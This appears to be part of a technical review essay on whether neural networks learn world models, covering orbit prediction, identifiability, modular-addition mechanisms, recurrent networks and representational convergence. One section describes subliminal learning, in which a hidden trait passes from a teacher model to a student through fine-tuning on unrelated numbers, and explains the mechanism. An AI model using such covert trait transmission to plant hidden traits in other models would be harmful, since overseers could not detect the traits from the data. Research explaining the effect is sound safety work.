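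Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and all five were nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that had the true state as its input.

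The difficulty of learning the masses from the orbits explains only part of the failure. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and these planets had at most a thousandth of the mass of our sun. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied two correct forces from every orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search again produced a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

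A smaller test used three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models, because the test covered only five solar systems and the prompt didn't identify the numbers to be predicted as forces.

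The orbit result does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the network did not choose actions or pursue goals. Whether the network has a world model depends on the definition. It predicts the next positions almost perfectly, which meets Richens and colleagues' requirement of accurate next-state predictions, but it fails Vafa and colleagues' requirement that a network apply the underlying state to new problems. Simulated planets follow ellipses, so a network can predict their positions from the shape and timing of each ellipse without computing a force.

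Failure after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that the information was absent. A network might hold the distance to the sun in a format that it can't learn to use with only a little extra training. Vafa and colleagues raise a similar objection to ordinary probes, which may find several possible states in a network's activity without showing which one the network uses.

They also ran the test on networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but after fine-tuning they tended to confuse different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves and 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. In Myhill–Nerode terms, it partly merged states that longer sequences of moves can distinguish but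 no single next move can.

Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better scores on their test also adapt better to new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. They support this with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, reported without their signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from their published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with better scores adapted worse. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the negative correlation. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy at judging who has more pieces, while an untrained one reached 75.4%, even though the untrained one did at least as well on both parts of the test. Learning to predict moves evidently gave the network useful information about the board that the test did not detect.

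## Do the training inputs determine which features of the world a model recovers?

The transformer that predicted planetary orbits could have learned masses and forces, or only the shapes of ellipses, because both descriptions fit the positions in its training data. The same ambiguity arises whenever a system learns from observations without access to their causes.

Suppose every picture in a data set shows the same lamp, but the lamp's height z₁ and brightness z₂ vary. An unknown function f turns these hidden, or latent, variables z = (z₁, z₂) into the picture x = f(z). A learner receives unlimited pictures but never a value of z. If f is invertible, each picture determines the lamp's state, but it is still unclear whether the pictures are enough to identify height and brightness as the right variables for describing that state.

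### Rotating the causes

Let the two causes be independent standard Gaussians, measured in suitable units. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Rotating the axes therefore doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees, combined with a reflection, gives

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

and these are also independent standard Gaussians. Now let f′ be the function that turns w back into z and then applies f. A world with causes w and function f′ produces exactly the same pictures, equally often, as a world with causes z and function f. No number of pictures can favour height and brightness over these two mixtures of them.

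Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem to factor analysis, an old statistical method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors. Whether the problem matters depends on which differences between representations we ignore. A linear probe could read the height from w as easily as from z, but someone looking for one neuron for height and another for brightness would not find them in w.

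Gaussians are a special case. If each cause is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂ are dependent, because d must be close to 0 when s is close to 2. If f is linear, and the causes are independent and non-Gaussian, the original axes are the only ones that give independent variables, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis uses this fact to separate signals that have been added together, such as voices recorded by several microphones.

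If f can be non-linear, the guarantee fails. For a given s, the difference d is uniform between −(2 − |s|) and 2 − |s|. Dividing d by 2 − |s| therefore gives a variable that is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever s is. We can also stretch s to make it uniform:

v₁ = sign(s) · (1 − (2 − |s|)²/4), v₂ = d/(2 − |s|).

The pair v has the same distribution as z, and we can calculate either pair from the other. But raising z₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 while z₂ stays at 0.5 moves v from (0.75, 0) to (0.91, 0.67), so changing one cause changes both new variables. Unlike a rotated pair, v is not a linear function of z, so a linear probe could recover the height from it only approximately.

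Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are infinitely many such solutions if f is unrestricted. The Darmois construction gives one of them. It replaces the first observed variable by its percentile, the second by its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and so on. The resulting variables are independent by construction. With two microphones in a room with two people talking, the first "voice" would just be a rescaled version of the first microphone's recording. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this works even if the true causes were not independent, so finding independent components is no evidence that the world has independent causes.

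### Twelve thousand attempts without labels

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that networks would nevertheless find "disentangled" representations, in which each underlying factor of the data changes only one entry. They mostly used variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few noisy numbers, and added various penalties to encourage those numbers to be independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such penalties cannot be enough. Any two or more independent causes with a probability density can be reshuffled, as in v, in infinitely many ways that keep their distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z must be entangled with respect to v, and no one can tell from the data whether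 z or v produced the pictures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data sets, so real data may still have some structure that a suitable learner would exploit. To see how existing methods did in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran each of six methods at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights.

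The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. There was no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors. Settings that scored best on one data set and measure did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time on a different data set and measure.

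The study tested small models of one type, and its scores depend on which axes a model uses. A model that has the right variables up to a rotation can still score low. The study is therefore good evidence that the penalties did not select the human-chosen factors, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the information.

### What restores uniqueness

According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), recovering identifiability requires extra structure. One option is to restrict f. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if there are two causes and f preserves angles, only a rotation remains undetermined, given some further assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead obtains uniqueness by assuming sparsity, meaning that each cause affects only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern.

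The other option is richer data. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives results for learners that have several views of the same hidden causes. Interventions can also help if they vary the causes separately. In an example from *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns from pairs of texts can't separate sentiment from topic if every pair that differs in one also differs in the other.

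A label for each observation can be enough, as the Gaussian example shows. Suppose each picture of the lamp is labelled u for "day" or "night". Height and brightness are independent within each group. Both have variance 1 by day, and at night only the variance of brightness changes, rising to 4. The rotated variables w₁ and w₂ are still independent by day, but at night their correlation is −0.6, so a learner that requires independence within both groups can reject them. If only the average brightness differed between day and night, w₁ and w₂ would stay independent within each group, and the label would not help rule out rotations.

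Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem that also excludes non-linear reshufflings. They assume that f is one-to-one, that any noise is independent of the causes and mathematically well behaved, and that the n causes are independent given u. They also assume that the distribution of each cause within a group has a certain form (an exponential family), which k functions of that cause describe. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both vary, k is 2 and the functions are zᵢ and zᵢ². Let T(z) list these functions for all the causes, and let λ(u) list their weights in group u. Without noise,

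log [p(x | u) / p(x | u₀)] = T(z)·(λ(u) − λ(u₀)) + a constant that does not depend on x.

The unknown f stretches or compresses the space of causes equally in every group, so its effect on p(x | u) cancels in the ratio between groups. Another model with the same distribution in every group must give the same ratios. If there are nk + 1 groups whose weights differ in enough directions, solving these equations shows that the two models' lists T must be the same up to a linear map and a shift. For two causes with varying means and variances, this takes five groups.

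That linear map could still mix the causes. If k is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions rule out mixing, so each recovered variable depends on only one true cause, although its scale may be distorted. If k is 1, mixing may remain, as with Gaussians that differ only in their means.

The proof closely resembles the one for the final embeddings of language models, with groups in place of tokens. The language-model theorem relates two models to each other, whereas this one is meant to relate a model to the world. This requires assuming that the world belongs to the family of models, with causes that are independent within each group. If the causes are not independent in this way, two models might match each other without matching the true causes.

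Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that satisfied the assumptions, with five causes and 40 groups of 1,000 samples. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true causes, while three versions of the ordinary variational autoencoder failed to recover the causes. *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the guarantee also requires infinite data, a sufficiently flexible model and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that the theorem also held for discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in that proof. Text is discrete, so the theorem does not directly cover language models.

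### A preference for simple functions

Engineers usually train networks on tasks such as predicting the next word, rather than on finding independent causes, so any knowledge of the causes is a by-product. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when networks should acquire this knowledge. By their definition, a representation Φ learns the world model if Φ(x) = T(z) for every z, where T is now a simple transformation, such as reordering the variables. This is a state model, and the causes need not be independent.

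Their theory relies on an inductive bias towards simple functions. They treat every variable as a list of bits, coded as 1 and −1. The product of several bits is their parity, and any function of the bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such products. The degree of the function is the number of bits in the largest product in that sum, so z₁ has degree 1 and z₁z₂ has degree 2. A network with a low-degree bias learns the solution whose steps have the lowest total degree.

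Suppose the true causes are the bits z₁ and z₂, each equal to ±1, and a rival representation stores w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₁z₂. The rival contains the same information, because z₂ = w₁w₂. A task whose answer is z₂ has degree 1 for a network that stores the true causes and degree 2 for one that stores the rival. For a task whose answer is z₁z₂, the degrees are reversed. Simplicity therefore favours the true causes only if tasks like z₂ are more common than tasks like z₁z₂.

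Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of this. For a single task, building a representation of the causes never lowers the total degree below that of the best direct solution. With many tasks, a shared representation can lower it. But if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible tasks, every representation that keeps the necessary information is equally good on average. If the sampling gives even slightly more weight to tasks with a low degree in the true causes, the lowest-degree solution recovers the causes, up to their order and signs, as the number of tasks grows without limit.

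This theorem relies on an assumption about the world's tasks rather than its causes, so it does not show that simplicity alone leads to the truth. If the tasks were simple in w₁ and w₂, the same argument would favour w₁ and w₂. The assumption may well be reasonable, since people choose many tasks because they concern variables that matter to them. The proof also requires that some tasks consist only of reporting the value of a hidden variable, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such tasks are unnecessary in many settings.

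The learner must also suit the tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an architecture can represent the wrong functions with low complexity, the least complex solution can mix the true causes in complicated ways. In small experiments, they replaced half of the ReLU functions in a network with functions that return their input or its square. The modified networks extended polynomials beyond the training range better than the originals. A transformer with a similar change predicted the motion of objects with new speeds and sizes better than a standard transformer, though both had almost no training error. These experiments measured predictions rather than the recovery of hidden variables, so they support the point about architecture more than the main theorem.

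### What training keeps

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studies networks in artificial environments with known hidden variables. Vakalis defines what a sufficient state must retain as the smallest set of variables needed to answer a given family of questions up to a given time ahead. For each variable in that set, Vakalis asks whether any training signal makes it reachable, whether it enters the network's state, and, if it was available by several routes, which route carries it. A variable counts as having entered the state, and so as represented in the loose sense, if a linear probe can read it well enough.

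In one environment, four hidden variables affected images that also contained a much more conspicuous distraction. The network had to reconstruct the images and predict some combinations of the hidden variables. When it had to predict one independent combination, one direction entered the part of the state under study, and each further independent combination, up to four, added another direction. Giving more weight to a single combination did not add a direction. In another environment, where every observation plainly showed the four variables, all four entered with reconstruction alone.

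A network may not represent a variable even when it can be estimated from the inputs. In another environment, a hidden coefficient determined how each frame depended on the one before. No single frame revealed the coefficient, but a simple predictor given products of successive frames explained 81% of its variance. Vakalis trained networks to predict the next token and found no trace of the coefficient with linear or small non-linear probes. Tracking it would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3%.

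When Vakalis added the task of predicting the coefficient, a probe on a network of the same type could explain 78% of the coefficient's variance. A second run memorised its training examples instead, until Vakalis gave the added task ten times as much weight. Vakalis calls the experiment exploratory, and a failed probe does not prove that the information was completely absent. Still, the experiment shows how weakly training data can favour recovering a feature. A perfect predictor would have needed the coefficient, but a network could come within a fraction of a percent of the best loss without it.

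In the last experiments, networks could get the same variable from two sources, individual frames and the system's response to actions over time. Vakalis predicted that the network would rely on whichever source increased the training loss more when removed. To find out which source it used, Vakalis replaced the information from one source with information from another episode. The network relied on the frames in both settings, including the one where removing the response information increased the loss more. When Vakalis removed the frame information during training, a probe explained 90% of the variable's variance, so the network could have used the response information instead.

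Vakalis trained 20 networks with the same architecture, data and training schedule, near the point where the slower route just begins to work. The variable became readable through that route in nine of them. The training inputs and the design of the learner therefore did not fully determine the outcome, because chance events in training also affected it. These small models, trained on artificial data, can't show how often this happens in larger networks.

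Unlimited data would determine the distribution of the observations, and therefore the best possible predictions. Identifying particular variables, such as height and brightness, also requires an assumption about the world. Researchers often cannot use the data to test that assumption, because other variables could have produced the same data. Assumptions about the learner are easier to test, because researchers can change the architecture, training task or seed and retrain the network.

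## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism?

Modular addition is a standard task for experiments that retrain a network and compare the results. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock face n is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Most of the experiments use n = 59, which gives only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Many networks produce the correct output every time.

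### Clocks and pizzas

The network first looks up a learned vector for each number. In many trained networks, these vectors lie on circles. On each circle, the number t is at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/n, so its coordinates are (cos wt, sin wt). The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding 1 to a number always turns its vector by the same angle, and a full turn leaves the vector unchanged, just as adding n leaves a number unchanged in modular addition.

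Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described networks that seemed to add the two angles, a procedure now called the clock. It uses the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the right answer. The identity multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with attention, the step in which it calculates how much each position in the input should draw on the others.

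Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention at a constant value and found a different procedure, the pizza. It averages the two input vectors. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

which lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. On a clock face with k = 1, the midpoints for 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 all lie in the direction of the number 2, at distances 1, 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre. The midpoint for 10 + 6, which also gives 4, is on the same line but on the opposite side. Each answer thus has a pair of opposite slices. ReLU neurons can merge the two sides because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the score for c becomes

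|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is a weakness because it can be 0, as it is for 11 + 5. The two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the answer. When n is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close to it. Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

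They used two tests to tell the procedures apart. The first divides the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b by its spread among all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza, because its score depends on a − b. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. The second test compares how a score responds to small changes in a's vector and in b's vector. The two responses should be the same for a pizza, which uses only the average of the vectors, but they usually differ for a clock. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

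Zhong and colleagues then varied the proportion of ordinary attention from 0 to 1. As it rose, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher proportions. The task was the same throughout, so the switch was due to the architecture.

These networks give the same answer to every question, but their scores differ, so they aren't functionally equivalent if we count the scores as outputs. Anyone who could see the scores could apply the first test without examining the network's internals. The two procedures also don't account for everything the networks learned. Zhong and colleagues classified only the networks whose input vectors were close enough to circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Their threshold was strict, but some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional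 curves instead.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can, for example, split a problem about division by 91 into problems about division by 7 and by 13. If a number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

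A prime such as 59 doesn't split this way, so the proposed algorithm uses an approximate version. Each frequency gives high scores to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the correct answer gets the maximum score from every frequency. With m frequencies, the total score of an answer c is a sum of m cosines, which reaches its maximum of m when c is correct.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, when n = 59, four random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When n = 5,900, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate in a wide range of settings,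 though deeper transformers needed an additional kind of wave after the first layer.

This account still allows clocks and pizzas to differ in their details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at the activity that enters the ReLU neurons, which is close to

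cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

for each neuron, where φ and φ′ are constants. If φ = φ′, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ,

so every neuron with that frequency combines the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The activity then fills a disc. In a clock it would form a circle, because it would depend only on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a supposed clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found a disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance.

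They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the distributions of these pairs for the two transformer designs were 0.024 apart, a small but statistically significant difference. The distribution for a simple network without attention, which adds the vectors for the two inputs, was 0.10 from one transformer design and 0.12 from the other.

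Another simple network, which keeps the two vectors side by side, is less similar. Its φ and φ′ vary independently, so its activity needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as the same class of shape. But a linear probe could recover the position of a from the torus and not from the disc, because swapping a and b doesn't change the point on the disc. If two representations are the same only when an invertible linear map turns one into the other, these networks have different representations.

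The reanalysis is strong evidence against the original explanation of the supposed clock, because it uses one of the original networks. It doesn't show that the clock and pizza networks work alike in every respect. The disc they share describes their activity on actual inputs. It does not alone explain why one network scored 0.33 and the other 0.99 on the test with small changes, which measures how they respond when their vectors move.

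Whether two networks have the same mechanism also depends on whether we count their frequencies as part of it. If two pizza networks have no frequency in common, no linear map can even partly predict one network's input vectors from the other's, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. But a clock and a pizza with the same frequencies could have identical input vectors. A linear comparison of input vectors would then rate the clock and the pizza as more alike than the two pizzas, although the two pizzas follow the same steps.

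Agreement between networks is less informative when their mechanisms are described more abstractly, just as it is when more kinds of change count as harmless. The approximate remainder algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines its waves, and the pizza algorithm doesn't specify how the ReLU layer turns the angle w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues ran through all the inputs to confirm that the layer does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points this out, then investigates how the layer does it.

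### Recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on tasks like those they give to animals. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward:

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b),

where xₜ is the input at step t and W and U are matrices of weights. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found a variety of solutions to each task and traced the differences to the starting weights.

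*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured this variety in 3,400 networks, with 50 random starts for each condition. The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a given frequency, and track position from speed and direction. The researchers trained the networks on each task to a similarly low error before comparing them.

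To compare behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied. This measure is coarse because two networks that make equally large but different mistakes count as alike. To compare dynamics, they fitted a matrix for each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones, and measured how much two networks' matrices differed after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. To compare weights, they measured how much the W matrices differed after the reordering of neurons that best aligned them.

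The measure of weights overstates how much the networks differ. Reordering the hidden units doesn't undo the sign flips that leave a tanh network's outputs unchanged, so the measured distance between functionally equivalent networks can be large.

| Change | Behaviour on longer trials | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
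| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on its initial random ones. More feature learning made the dynamics more consistent across networks but made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, possibly because the networks overfitted the training trials. Networks can therefore have similar dynamics on the training task but behave differently in other conditions.

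The results for dynamics suggest that training finds a narrower range of solutions to harder tasks, even if, as Theiss and colleagues argued, spare neurons make more solutions possible. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning fixed to get their result for larger networks, but widening an ordinary recurrent network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike.

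When Huang and colleagues compared patterns of activity by canonical correlation, the four changes affected the similarity of these patterns differently from the similarity of dynamics, so the results on dynamics don't establish how similar the representations are. Some parts of a network can also be more consistent across training runs than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons that produced one rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest in nearly every run, but the way three other rhythms shared neurons varied between runs.

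Agreement between runs may also come more from the training method than from the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports an experiment that penalised each new network if earlier networks' activity could linearly predict its own. The new networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the stable states that the usual solutions use. Some did better than the usual networks under difficult new conditions. The tasks evidently allowed the new solutions, but ordinary training didn't find them.

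### Grid cells

A longer dispute concerns path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movement. Rats and other mammals have neurons called grid cells. Each one is active when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop similar units, which suggested that the task explains why brains have grid cells.

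Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* by varying the networks' design on a large scale. The networks almost always learned to path integrate but almost never developed grid-like units unless the researchers had chosen and tuned the target outputs to produce them. Researchers can train a network to path integrate by having it output its coordinates, for example, or the activity of simulated neurons that each respond to a particular place. Schaeffer and colleagues report that even the grid-like units that did appear lacked key properties of real grid cells.

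*The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites two papers from 2023 that continued the exchange. In one, Surya Ganguli and co-authors presented a unified theory of how grid cells arise. In the other, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others reported that self-supervised training, which does not use position labels, can produce grid cells in several modules. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore held only that training on path integration alone rarely produces grid cells, not that networks can't learn them.

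*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review, argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for position if the brain must also perform path integration, which means calculating the next code from the current one and a movement. If the code only has to be efficient, the best one uses cells that each respond to several randomly placed spots. The review concedes that any of many choices in architecture, training or regularisation may have caused a pattern found in a trained network.

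I think these positions are compatible, because the optimal solution can differ from the one training produces. Path integration may well be part of why grid cells exist, but a network can learn to path-integrate without them.

### Two ways to draw a skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare networks produced by very different kinds of search. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The picture shows the network's behaviour on all its intended inputs, and one can draw each neuron's activity the same way.

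One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a network. The site offered 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program varied the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons. There was no fixed target, and one line of breeding led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in ordinary layers without changing the computation. They then trained a network with the same layout but random initial weights to draw the same skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

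The neurons differ between the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and the neurons show only 24 distinct patterns of activity. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and patchy, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

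Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms for a job that one could do, such as drawing both sides of a symmetrical face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They picked the single-weight examples to show both networks at their best, while trying to keep them representative, and published the full set. They also considered whether rotating the neurons' axes might reveal hidden order, but changing the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes, gave the same contrast between the two networks.

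This is a convincing example of matching behaviour with different internals, but it is less clear that gradient descent caused the difference. The breeding process favoured networks that still drew something appealing after small random changes, because those networks had offspring worth choosing. The trained network was not selected this way, so it is not too surprising that small changes ruin its picture. The bred network also grew piece by piece, whereas the trained one began with a full set of layers and random weights throughout.

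The paper's claim about large models has much weaker support. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that language models may have the same kind of disorder and that it may harm generalisation, creativity and later learning. The hypothesis relies heavily on an analogy between one network's picture and everything a language model can output. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 all three times for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

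The example shows that the objects affected the answer, but not that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different objects. A single mechanism that received a wrong number would make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but reply that the disorder could persist behind correct answers. The skull shows that this is possible, so testing the hypothesis requires evidence from inside large models. That evidence would also need to distinguish harmful duplication from useful duplication, such as the pizza networks' several circles, which are redundant in a sense but correct each other's errors.

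### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Starting weights can also affect what a network learns from data that seem unrelated to the result. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers give a teacher model a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on those numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

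They also found that it generally requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or starting weights. A simplified case shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount Δ that gives it the trait. Let J be the matrix that states how much each output on the unrelated inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of the two changes is

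Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the change had no effect on those outputs. If Δ was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also moves it towards the trait. If the two models had started from different weights, their outputs would differ mostly for that reason, and there would be no reason to expect the two changes to point in similar directions. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, but it covers only a single small step, and fine-tuning takes many.

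The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, whether the trait passes on depends on which weights the student can change as well as on shared starting weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can check this properly only on open models.

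The student may also inherit more than one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the signal partly carries over to clusters of related traits. Similar traits tend to strengthen together early in training, and the effects become more distinct later. So what the student learns from the numbers depends on which traits its weights already link, and we can't identify those links from the numbers alone.

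## Do large models trained separately converge on one representation?

Retraining a small network on the same task can change its internals, but large models may vary less. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, those with different architectures, training objectives and data are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and under the hypothesis, a model trained on either images or text comes to represent the scene.

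The models have layers of different widths, so nobody can compare them neuron by neuron. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each model represents similarly. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give pictures to the vision model and the pictures' captions to the language model.

### Two measures on five points

Their main measure is mutual nearest neighbours, computed over n pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they find the k other pictures whose activity patterns in the vision model are closest to that picture's, and the k other captions whose patterns in the language model are closest to that caption's. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n pairs.

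The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be the table of one model's activity, with a row for each input, let Y be the table for the other model, and shift every column so that its mean is 0. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between the two models' similarity matrices, each read as one long list of numbers.

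Suppose that three networks each have a single neuron in the layer we compare, with these activities for five inputs:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 3 | 6 | −20 |
| Car | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Lorry | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With k = 1, suppose that in A the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the lorry, and the horse's nearest neighbour is the dog. B is the same except that the horse's nearest neighbour is the car. Four of the five nearest neighbours match, so the score for A and B is 4/5 = 0.8. All five are the same in C as in A, so the score for A and C is 1.

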